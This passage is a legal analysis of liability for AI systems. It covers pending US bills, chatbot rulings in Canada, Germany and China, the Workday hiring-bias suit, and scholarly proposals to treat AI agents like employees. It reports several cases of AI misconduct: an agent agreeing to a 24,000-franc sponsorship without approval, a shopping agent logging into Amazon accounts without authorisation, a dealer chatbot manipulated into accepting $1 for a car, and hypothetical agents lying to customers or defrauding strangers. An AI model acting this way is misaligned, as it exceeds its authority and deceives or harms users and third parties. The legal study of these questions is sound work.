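The bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. Congress can usually make civil liability retroactive if it says so clearly. The provision makes sense as a way to compensate families who have already lost someone, but the sponsors' argument that liability encourages safety does not support it, because a developer cannot go back and take more care over a model it released in 2024.

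In Europe the sharpest disagreement is over the development-risk defence. Critics argue that it makes the injured person bear the loss from an experiment that profits the company, while supporters argue that a maker cannot prevent, or easily insure against, a danger unknown to science. EU lawmakers kept the defence but let individual countries remove it, leaving part of the argument unresolved.

### Prospects in Congress and the CLAIM Act

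Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee the same day. BillTrack50 (2025) lists five sponsors and no later action. Like the Hawley and Murphy bill on hacking, it will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it. Its chances look poor because Hawley's calls for AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, as Roll Call reported in October 2026.

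The idea has some support among other conservatives. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws partly on a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes business-friendly state laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another proposal, the Trump America AI Act, which would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. This negligence standard would leave harm from unforeseeable behaviour uncompensated.

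Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is a discussion draft, not yet a bill, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The House proposal would help third parties sue AI developers. They would sue for damages over harm caused by the developers' AI agents, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. These short accounts do not give the standard of liability.

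The focus on third parties still matters because American product liability protects them less well than it protects customers. If the final text made developers strictly liable to third parties, it would go further than the AI LEAD Act. If it instead required proof of carelessness, it would probably help mainly by removing other obstacles, such as the rule against recovering purely financial loss.

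## Agency arguments in court: Air Canada, Workday and a Hangzhou chatbot

Product liability does little for someone who has lost only money or the chance of a job, which are the usual losses when a company uses AI to answer customers or sort job applicants. People with such losses have tried to hold companies responsible for the software's answers or decisions. None of the tribunals discussed below held that software was a legal agent, although commentators sometimes describe the results as the beginning of an agency law for AI. The legal agent in the best-known American case is a company.

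### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot said that travellers could apply for the discount after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

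Moffatt took the claim, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument was weak even if the chatbot was a legal agent, because a principal is normally liable for what its agents tell customers on its behalf. Rivers rejected it without relying on agency law, holding that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

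The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed in this tort, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tort is one of the narrow exceptions to the rule on pure economic loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling a service to a customer. The stranger in the party-supplies fraud has no such relationship with the companies behind the AI agent.

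Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he had very little evidence. The airline gave him no information about how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Air Canada never argued that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the answer, but an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly still could.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put claimants where they would have been without the statement, and without it Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice. Rivers instead treated the bereavement fare as the market price of the flights, so the award matched the refund the chatbot had described. This may be why people remember *Moffatt* as the case in which a chatbot's promise bound an airline. But Rivers did not find that the chatbot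 had made a contract, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

### A German chatbot and the defence of unforeseeability

Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, has since made the argument that Air Canada left out. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick und Dr. Nick". In April 2025 the chatbot on its website answered that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had completed specialist training. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law.

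Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its answers were unforeseeable, because an outside firm had trained it only on Aesthetify's material, none of which contained the false claim. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments in a 2026 judgment that Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, has published. The judges held that the answers were Aesthetify's own conduct, because it had put the chatbot into operation and had enough control over it. They compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from users' answers. Germany's highest civil court had already treated that program as a technical means by which its provider acts.

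On this reasoning, it doesn't matter whether the company could foresee the answer. Foreseeability would have mattered if the chatbot had been a third party whose misconduct Aesthetify had a duty to prevent, but the court held that it was not. The judges added that the company would have lost even then. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and a careful business would have realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. Aesthetify easily stopped the false claims after the complaint by adding a new instruction and a keyword filter, and it could have done so before launch.

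The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions, or whether a misled patient could obtain damages. The association won €260 for the cost of its warning letter and an injunction, which does not require fault under German law. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend of courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what chatbots say on their own websites. Strict liability describes the German decision better than *Moffatt*, where carelessness was part of the claim. But Rivers inferred carelessness so readily that the practical difference may be small. The law firm found no similar American decision as of June 2026. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator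 Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports that a court in Hamburg has also held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for publishing a false claim that a German association received government funding.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs he applied for through it. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

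Federal discrimination statutes mainly regulate employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. But the statutes define an employer to include its agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed some of his claims in July 2024 but let others go ahead on the theory that Workday was an agent of employers. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and passing others on.

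According to the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), the judge said that a company selling spreadsheet software would not be an employer's agent merely because the employer used a spreadsheet to filter applicants in a discriminatory way. The spreadsheet company takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

#### Who the legal agent is

The alleged agent is therefore Workday the company. The employers are its principals, and the software is the tool it uses to do the work. Lawyers and journalists often get this wrong. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, correctly describes the theory as making Workday an agent of the employers, but adds that the court thought Workday's "AI tools could function as the employer's agent". *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) makes the same mistake.

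The mistake matters because it changes who pays. If the software were the legal agent, its principal would normally be liable for what it does. In *Mobley* the claim is against the agent itself, Workday, which can be liable because the statutes count an employer's agent as an employer. Unlike its software, Workday can also agree to act for an employer and can pay damages.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, reaches a similar conclusion from agency law in general. AI systems cannot hold property or lose a licence. They also cannot be subagents (helpers whom a legal agent appoints), because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal. The paper concludes that the company providing the service is the only plausible legal agent and is fully responsible for what its AI agents do. However, the company is not the user's agent in every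 arrangement. Someone who asks an airline's AI agent to book a flight is dealing with the airline as an outsider, as Moffatt was, and is not the airline's principal.

#### Bias that nobody intended

Mobley's surviving federal claims rely on disparate impact. Under this theory, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. The theory is therefore well suited to emergent behaviour. Suppose a screening model learned from past hiring decisions to give low scores to people with career gaps, and this excluded many applicants who had been ill. Workday could not defend itself by showing that nobody programmed or predicted the pattern.

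The claimants still have to prove that such a pattern exists. In March 2026 they alleged that Workday's tools used data such as career interruptions and medical leave, which often accompany conditions like cancer and asthma. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would rule out bias from using those characteristics directly, but not bias through data that correlate with them.

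#### The state of the case

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the decision was preliminary and the bar was low. At that stage, the judge required only that the claimants allege a common policy, which they did by claiming that employers' applicants were all rated or filtered by Workday's AI.

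On 6 March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination statute lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that she also dismissed some California-law claims and one claimant's disability claim, but gave the claimants three weeks to revise them. The California claims were back in the case by June, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California law did not protect people outside the state who were applying for jobs outside it. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held the law could apply because the alleged discrimination took place at Workday's California headquarters.

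More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse the claimants' request for broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says the case lumps together three features built by two companies and trained on different data. It also says each customer switches on and configures the features for itself. Judge Lin does not appear to have ruled on either request by early December.

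These arguments against group litigation could also weaken the agency theory. If each employer chose the settings and made the decisions, it is harder to argue that employers delegated the screening to Workday. No court has yet found that Workday was anyone's agent or that its software discriminated. In July 2024 the court ruled only that the allegations, if true, would be enough.

### The Hangzhou chatbot's promise

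On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese AI app about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot replied that it was right and wrote, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,000), according to City News Service. After Liang supplied the university's own admissions information, the chatbot wrote that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

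The court dismissed the claim. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first tort case over a generative AI 'hallucination'", 2026), a People's Court Daily report carried by Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, the judges held that the promise bound nobody. AI has no legal personality, so it could not make a promise of its own. The promise was not the company's either, because the company had not used the chatbot to set or convey such a term and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated. The judges also held that Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer of compensation.

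CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the Hangzhou judges expressly considered agency and refused to treat the app as the company's agent, representative or messenger. Denying the app legal personality helped the company avoid liability, whereas in Canada, denying that the chatbot was a separate entity made the airline liable. The outcomes differed because the Canadian tribunal attributed the software's output to the company and the Hangzhou court did not. The Canadian and German chatbots were answering questions about the businesses on whose sites they appeared, while Liang was using a general-purpose app, although its promise did concern its own provider's money.

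The tribunals also disagreed about how far people may trust a chatbot. Rivers saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The Hamm judges thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to disbelieve its answers.

#### Fault, not product liability

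Liang also said that the false information had misled him and made him miss an opportunity to apply. The court assessed this claim under the general fault rule in China's Civil Code and declined to apply strict product liability. It classified generative AI as a service, with no specific fixed use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality. It added that the information such services generate is not usually highly dangerous, and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

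The court's remaining reason directly concerns emergent behaviour. The court thought product liability unsuitable because providers lack sufficient ability to foresee and control what their models generate. The recitals of the EU product liability directive start from the same fact but reach the opposite conclusion. Unpredictability can support either view because it makes blaming the developer less fair, but also means that somebody other than the victim may be better placed to absorb the loss.

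Under the fault rule, the court set out what a careful provider should do:

- It must strictly guard against content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads this as a duty to achieve a result, so the provider is at fault as soon as the model generates such content.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with more specific warnings where serious interests are at stake.
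- It must use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy, such as having the model look up documents before it answers.

The company had displayed warnings and used such methods, so it was not at fault. Higher standards apply to health care, counselling and emotional companionship services. The Chinese court might therefore have looked at a case like *Garcia* quite differently, even without calling the app a product.

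Liang would also have lost under a stricter rule, because he proved no actual loss and the court found that the false information had not materially affected the application decision. Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final, but it does not bind other Chinese courts. It also leaves open what a provider would owe a physically injured person.

### Contracts made by software

American law deals more directly with software that makes contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has enacted, allows programs to form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Under a federal statute from 2000, a contract is likewise not invalid merely because software formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Under these laws, an online shop cannot escape an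 order merely because no employee read it.

The model statute calls such programs "electronic agents", which adds to the confusion. Its official comments describe them as tools, and say that a tool's user is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters anticipated that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, not just automatically, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

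The same rules apply to customers who use AI agents. If an AI agent shopping for party supplies orders 4,000 balloons instead of 40, and the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake, the user may have to pay. The model statute sometimes lets an individual undo her own mistake when dealing with a seller's software, but in this case her software made the mistake. Frankfurt Kurnit expects liability to depend on how much authority the user delegated, how she set up the AI agent and what confirmations it required.

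The user's permission also may not protect the AI company from claims by others. In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had told the agent to log in, but Amazon had not authorised it. The judge found that Amazon would probably succeed under the federal hacking statute and the California hacking statute that LASST invokes against OpenAI. Perplexity appealed.

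### An offer no human would make

A customer asks a furniture shop's AI agent why her sofa is late. The agent apologises and offers her the shop's $40,000 delivery van for $1. She accepts, and the agent confirms a sale that nobody at the shop had imagined.

The electronic-transactions statutes remove only the objection that no human was involved. Ordinary contract law still applies, and the customer will almost certainly lose under it. Words count as an offer only if a reasonable person would take them as one, and a buyer cannot hold a seller to a price that she knows or should know is a mistake. In December 2023 a man told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said, and got it to accept $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe. He had an even weaker claim because he had caused the mistake himself.

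Applying agency law to the software would probably give the same result. The shop had not given the AI agent actual authority to sell vans. Apparent authority depends on what the shop had led customers to believe, and few people would expect a delivery assistant to have authority to sell the shop's vans. But if the shop learned of the sale and still kept the money, it would have ratified the sale and would be bound by it.

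The problem is harder if the price is $30,000. That could be a real discount on a used van, and the customer may accept in good faith. In *Donovan v. RRL* (2001), a newspaper advertised a Jaguar for about $26,000 when the dealer meant to ask $38,000. The Supreme Court of California let the dealer cancel the sale, even though the buyer had done nothing wrong. But that advertisement contained an identifiable human error. No one at the furniture shop was mistaken about the van's price, because no one there was thinking about selling it.

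In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whether a seller had known that its buyers were mistaken when its trading software sold them cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, which made sense because the program did only what he had written. That test would not work for an AI agent whose behaviour no programmer chose.

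The company is therefore most exposed to liability when the AI agent's unforeseen act is ordinary. If the agent invents a 15% discount for nurses, customers will reasonably believe it, because shops do offer such discounts. Liability in contract depends on what the customer could reasonably believe, whereas liability in negligence depends on what the company could reasonably foresee. A plausible offer may bind a company that had taken every precaution, although a strange one may fail both tests.

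A claim like Moffatt's would add little. If the customer paid a driver $150 to collect the van, she might recover that sum, but not the van itself, provided she had reasonably believed the offer and the shop had been careless. *Mobley* would not help her, because it interprets the word "agent" in discrimination statutes.

None of these decisions helps someone who never dealt with the company, such as the stranger in the party-supplies fraud. She would still need a court to extend respondeat superior to software.

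## The proposal to treat an AI system like an employee

Several scholars argue that courts should extend respondeat superior to software. A company would then be liable for harm caused by its AI system roughly as it is for harm caused by its employees, and a victim would not have to prove that anyone at the company had been careless.

Courts have not treated AI systems like employees. The tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the chatbot as part of a website, and in *Mobley* the alleged legal agent is a company. An official comment in the Third Restatement of Agency (2006) also conflicts with the proposal. It classes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions "in ways unanticipated by its designer or user". However, the comment describes programs "at present", and supporters of the proposal think it is out of date.

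### Lior's argument

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, makes the case in roughly five steps:

1. People build AI systems to do things for people. An employee goes home in the evening and has a life of her own, but an AI system works for somebody else from the day someone switches it on.
2. That somebody, the principal, also controls the system by choosing its tasks and supervising it.
3. An AI system owns nothing. It is therefore judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award.
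4. A victim can do little to protect herself from the system. The principal can train it better, watch it more closely, buy insurance or use it less.
5. The principal should therefore pay for the harm the system does, whether or not the principal was careless.

Emergent behaviour challenges the second step most. If the makers of an AI system cannot predict what it will do, it is fair to ask in what sense anyone controls it. Lior relies on the factors that the older Second Restatement of Agency lists for identifying a "servant", the old word for an employee. They include how far the master may control the details of the work, how much skill the work needs and how long the relationship lasts. The legal question here is whether the master has the right to control the work, even if that control sometimes fails. A delivery firm, for example, is liable when its driver runs a red light, although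 the firm is not steering. Lior even thinks that unpredictability makes an AI system more like a human agent.

The fourth step is a general argument for strict liability and doesn't depend on comparing software with employees. A company that owes only reasonable care doesn't have to pay for accidents that happen despite that care, however many robots it runs. Under strict liability it has to pay for those accidents too, which gives it a reason to consider whether it needs so many robots.

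Lior accepts that "vicarious" does not quite describe a principal's liability for an AI system. An employee who injures someone is personally liable, and her employer can in principle recover the money from her. Software cannot be liable, so the principal's liability would be primary, and the principal would have nobody to recover the money from. An insurance policy that covers only vicarious liability might not cover this.

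### Who is the principal?

An AI agent may have a developer, a deployer, an owner and a user, and any of them might be the "employer". Lior compares two ways of choosing among them. Under Israel's Agency Law of 1965, which focuses on the errand, the principal would be whoever sent the system to do the task. Under American law, which focuses on the relationship, it would be whoever has the most power to supervise and direct the system. Lior prefers the American approach because an AI system works continuously rather than on a single errand, and because the person in control is best placed to prevent harm.

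She opposes a statute that names the principal in advance. She expects the developer to have most of the control while a type of system is new, and the operator or owner to be the principal more often as it becomes common. If several companies share control, the victim can recover the whole sum from any of them.

One of Lior's examples is a security robot that ran over a small child at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. If the centre owned the robot and chose its route, she would probably treat the centre as the principal. The designer would become a second principal if it already knew of the malfunction and had failed to update the software. That seems fair, but a designer who knows of a dangerous defect and doesn't fix it is careless. This makes fault a way of choosing the principal, although the proposal was supposed to make fault irrelevant.

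*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) places liability on whoever "deploys" the machine, which can include users as well as the companies that distribute the machine. The machine carries out the user's tasks, not the manufacturer's, which makes the user look like the employer. But its behaviour also reflects purposes its designers built into it.

In the party-supplies fraud, if the principal is whoever sent the AI agent on the errand, the user owes the stranger $5,000 for a fraud she had no reason to expect. If the principal is whoever could best supervise the agent, the company running the shopping service and the developer are more likely to pay. The second result seems better because the user cannot retrain the model, but the stranger may not know whom to sue until someone has worked out what each company could control.

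### Judging the machine's conduct

An employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort. Lior gives this requirement little weight, but Huberman insists on a version of it. Without it, the owner of a self-driving car would be liable if the car hit a child who ran out from behind a van, even if no driver could have stopped in time. Huberman calls this absolute liability and considers it foreign to tort law.

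A claimant under Huberman's theory must prove that the machine did something that would be a tort if a person had done it, that the defendant deployed the machine, and that the harm occurred in the course of deployment. The court judges the machine by its conduct, so nobody has to examine the software. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian was negligent if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign.

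Huberman draws on three examples by Ryan Abbott, another law professor. In the first, a crane operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. In the second, the operator does everything right, but the crane is defective and tips over. In the third, a computer operates the crane and misjudges where to put down the frame. Existing law treats the computer's mistake like the defective crane, as a matter for product liability. Abbott thinks the law should treat it like the human operator's mistake, because the action and the injury are the same.

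Calling a machine negligent means treating it as an actor. Huberman defends this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". For example, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, whatever is going on inside it. Huberman adopts this stance as a legal fiction, so a judge can use it without deciding whether machines have minds.

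Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar position in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), but they start from the fact that many legal rules, such as those against fraud, depend on what somebody intended. If AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape such a rule by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold programs to objective standards, and they stress that this means holding the people and companies who design, deploy and use the programs to those standards. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could ignore intention and either require reasonable care or impose strict liability.

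Their view is more flexible than Lior's and less generous to victims. Under Lior's approach, the principal always pays, while a company that owes only reasonable care may escape liability by showing it was careful. A presumption limited to foreseeable consequences also does little for someone harmed by conduct nobody could have foreseen.

### Scope of employment under section 7.07

Under section 7.07 of the Third Restatement of Agency, an employer is liable for an employee's tort if the employee was acting within the scope of employment. This covers work that the employer assigned and any course of conduct subject to the employer's control. It does not cover an independent course of conduct "not intended by the employee to serve any purpose ...".

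Under this wording, it does not matter whether the employer could have foreseen the harm. Suppose a shop tells its AI agent to reduce refunds, and the agent starts falsely telling customers that the deadline for returns has passed. In a negligence claim, the shop could argue that nobody could have predicted the lies. Under section 7.07, the court would instead look at the assigned task, and the shop would be liable because the lies served the task of reducing refunds. It would be liable even if it had tested the agent thoroughly and the lies surprised everyone.

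The word "intended" is hard to apply to an AI system. Lior thinks that this exclusion can never apply to one because it has no purposes except those that people gave it. She thinks its typical fault is excessive loyalty. For example, she cites a researcher who asked humanoid robots to touch their left ear with their right hand, and most of the time they tried to move the hand straight through the head. On this view, everything an AI system does is within the scope of its employment, including the fraud on the stranger, which Ramakrishnan would exclude.

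Lior wrote in 2020, when most AI systems did one job. Her claim is harder to accept for a general-purpose model whose training can give it goals that nobody assigned. She could still argue that the principal should be liable when a system pursues such a goal, but she would be arguing to change section 7.07 rather than apply it.

Huberman instead sets the limit by the risks that come with the work. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, causing the ship to fall against the dock and damage it. The sailor was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because drunken sailors regularly crossed the dock and damage to it was a characteristic risk of the enterprise. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held an organisation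 that ran a residential home liable for an employee's sexual assault of children there, because the job had materially increased the risk. Under the wording of section 7.07, both employers might well have escaped liability.

Huberman would hold a deployer liable for harm that is characteristic of deploying the machine for its task. A self-driving car's driving errors clearly qualify. But a car might also experiment with saving energy and start its engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery, and the exhaust might kill someone. Huberman thinks this death may fall outside the scope of deployment, because it has little to do with driving.

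That result is uncomfortable because accidents like the death in the garage are the ones for which victims would need a new rule. Huberman does not require anyone to have foreseen the particular act, but a court must still decide which risks are characteristic of a machine, and it is unlikely to include a danger that nobody has thought of. The approach is more promising for the defrauded stranger, because a company that lets a persuasive program talk to strangers and handle money arguably increases the risk of fraud, whatever task the program was given.

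### Frolic and detour

When an employee departs from her duties, courts traditionally hold her employer liable for harm she causes on a detour but not on a frolic. A delivery driver who leaves her route to buy a sandwich is on a detour, while one who takes the van to the seaside for the weekend is on a frolic.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies the distinction to "autonomous drift", in which an AI agent changes its own goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user. A court would reconstruct what happened from the interaction log, which records the user's instructions and everything the agent then did. If a chain of steps connects the user's goal to the harmful act, the act was a means to that goal, though perhaps an unauthorised one. If the agent substituted a new goal that the user never had a chance to approve, it was on a frolic.

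The clearest frolic among Yao's cases is a scenario based partly on the complaint in *Garcia*. A vulnerable user talks to a companion chatbot over a long period, and the chatbot gradually starts to encourage self-harm. The user never asked for this, and nothing in the log connects it with what he wanted from the conversation. Yao concludes that the user bears no responsibility and that the developer is strictly liable for a design defect, because the chatbot had no way to check whether the conversation was still serving the user's purpose, especially once it reached a sensitive subject.

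The employment analogy helps the family less than it seems to. A finding of frolic frees the employer from liability, but here the victim is in the employer's position, and nobody was going to sue him. The finding may still help his family if the developer tries to blame him. But the developer is liable as the maker of a defective product, not as a principal, so the family must overcome the usual obstacles to a product claim. Liability would not be very strict in a state that follows the Third Restatement on design defects, because the family would have to show a foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative design.

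Yao does not count a second case as a frolic. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend.

The agent committed to the sponsorship to get Heyneman into Davos, so it had not substituted a new goal for his. Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the result and left the methods to the agent. On that comparison, he generally should not be liable for the methods. Liability could instead fall on the developer or deployer for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Lior, by contrast, treats an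 AI system as a servant under its principal's close direction. Yao's description is closer to how people use AI agents, since they use them to avoid supervising every step.

Yao's method would not help the stranger in the party-supplies fraud much. The fraud looks like a frolic, so the user would owe her nothing. Her claim against the developer would be for product liability, which generally does not cover purely financial loss.

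The log may be a problem because the developer or deployer usually controls it. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design and, in some cases, require the company to prove its account of what happened.

### Fraud and other wrongs that negligence misses

The proposal's main strength is that it can provide a remedy where negligence law provides none. Ramakrishnan, who opposes it, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to keep her online business profitable. The agent defrauds an innocent person. Even if the developer took no care at all, the rule in *Ultramares* prevents the victim from recovering the money in negligence.

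To show how badly the rule on pure economic loss fits AI agents, Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who trains parrots. One parrot escapes and makes intelligent-sounding remarks about the markets, and someone who acts on them loses money. The trader owes that person nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. The rule treats the developer of an AI agent that deceives people the same way as the parrot's owner, though most people would see a large difference between the agent and the parrot.

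Vicarious liability avoids the problem because the victim's claim would be for fraud rather than carelessness. She would still have to show that the fraud was within the scope of the AI agent's task. The user's business instruction makes that plausible, because the fraud was a means of keeping the business profitable.

The same reasoning covers some non-financial losses. Suppose a shop uses an AI system to detain suspected shoplifters, and it locks the doors on a customer who has done nothing suspicious. Common-law courts mostly protect people against deliberate but not careless imprisonment, so a claim that the developer failed to test the system would probably fail. A claim that treats the system's act as the company's own false imprisonment might succeed.

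Such claims also avoid any argument about how careful a machine ought to be, because the court only has to compare what the system did with the definition of fraud or false imprisonment. Ramakrishnan answers the objection that software cannot intend to deceive by arguing that a system capable of pursuing goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Ayres and Balkin disagree, but they would let a court ascribe an intention to the program, which leads to much the same result.

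Even so, the remedy is incomplete. A testing company might have grossly failed to check whether the model was prone to fraud, or a supplier might have provided the bad data from which the model learned to commit fraud. Neither is plausibly the model's principal, so the victim could not hold either liable this way. This is one reason Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care in negligence instead.

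### What is a careless machine?

Most accidents don't involve fraud, so a court applying Huberman's theory must usually decide whether the machine was negligent. Ramakrishnan argues that this is often the wrong question and sometimes has no answer.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible, and the user eats it. If the chatbot made up the answer, a court might compare it to a professional who invents information for a client. If it took the answer from a faulty database that the developer had supplied, the court would have to consider whether it was reasonable for the chatbot to rely on its own developer. If so, the chatbot was not negligent and the developer is not vicariously liable, even though the developer chose the database. The victim would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim instead.

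A model may also produce an answer, such as a medical diagnosis, without any reasoning that a court could assess. The court could instead judge the model by its results, an approach Ramakrishnan attributes to Mihailis Diamantis, among others. Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025) proposes a negligence standard for AI. Under this approach, a model is negligent if it performs worse than a suitable statistical baseline. A court might compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, or a self-driving car's crash rate with that of ordinary cars.

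The idea is attractive because it replaces speculation about a machine's reasoning with numbers that a court can check. However, it is hard to apply to lawsuits over individual injuries. If competent doctors miss 5 cancers in every 100 and a model misses 4, the model passes, and none of the four patients whose cancers it missed can recover damages, even if any doctor would have seen one of those cancers. If the model misses 7, it fails, but it is unclear whether all seven patients should recover damages or whether the developer owes damages only for the two misses beyond the doctors' five.

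Ramakrishnan raises two further problems. The first is circularity. Once nearly all doctors use the same model, their error rate is the model's error rate, so the model can never fall below the baseline. A court could keep using figures from before doctors adopted the model, but the standard would stay low while the technology improved.

The other problem is that there may be nothing suitable to compare a general-purpose model with. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a whole house, malfunctions and burns it down. No human does that job, so the court might compare the assistant with other AI assistants. The court would then have to decide whether those assistants must have the same architecture, computing power or surrounding software, or do the same range of tasks. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose.

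This objection is much stronger against some uses of AI than others. A self-driving car does what human drivers do on the same roads, so Huberman's question about the reasonable driver works well enough without statistics. The comparison with a person becomes less useful as an AI system does more things that no person has done.

Lior's version avoids the baseline problem if the principal pays whether or not the machine was negligent. But the car's owner would then pay even for an accident that no driver could have prevented, which is the result Huberman wanted to avoid.

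### Open models and identity checks

Vicarious liability depends on a continuing relationship between principal and agent. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's knowledge. Suppose a user does this and the model falsely tells him that a neighbour is a convicted arsonist. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that trains a young man for a job. If the man later commits a tort while working for somebody else, he is not acting for the charity. The developer is therefore not liable as a principal for the false statement, even if it did nothing to make the model safer before publishing it.

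Supporters can answer that the person who runs the model is its new principal. That may be enough if he runs a solvent business, but it does not help if he used the model to make a biological weapon, because he probably could not pay the victims.

Liability for a model's negligence could also encourage developers to take the wrong precautions. Suppose a model is very good at finding security flaws, which makes it useful to both defenders and attackers. The developer could train it to refuse suspicious requests, or could verify users' identities and give approved users a version that helps readily. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer who is liable for its model's negligence has a reason to choose refusals, even if identity checks are equally good or better at preventing misuse.

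Suppose 100 attackers try to use a model. Refusals alone would stop 90 of them, and identity checks alone would stop 95. The ten who get past the refusals tell lies that a careful person would also have believed, so the model was not negligent and the developer is not vicariously liable. The five who get past the identity checks reach a model that helps them despite clear signs of bad intent. That model looks negligent, so the developer pays for all five attacks, and the safer system costs it more.

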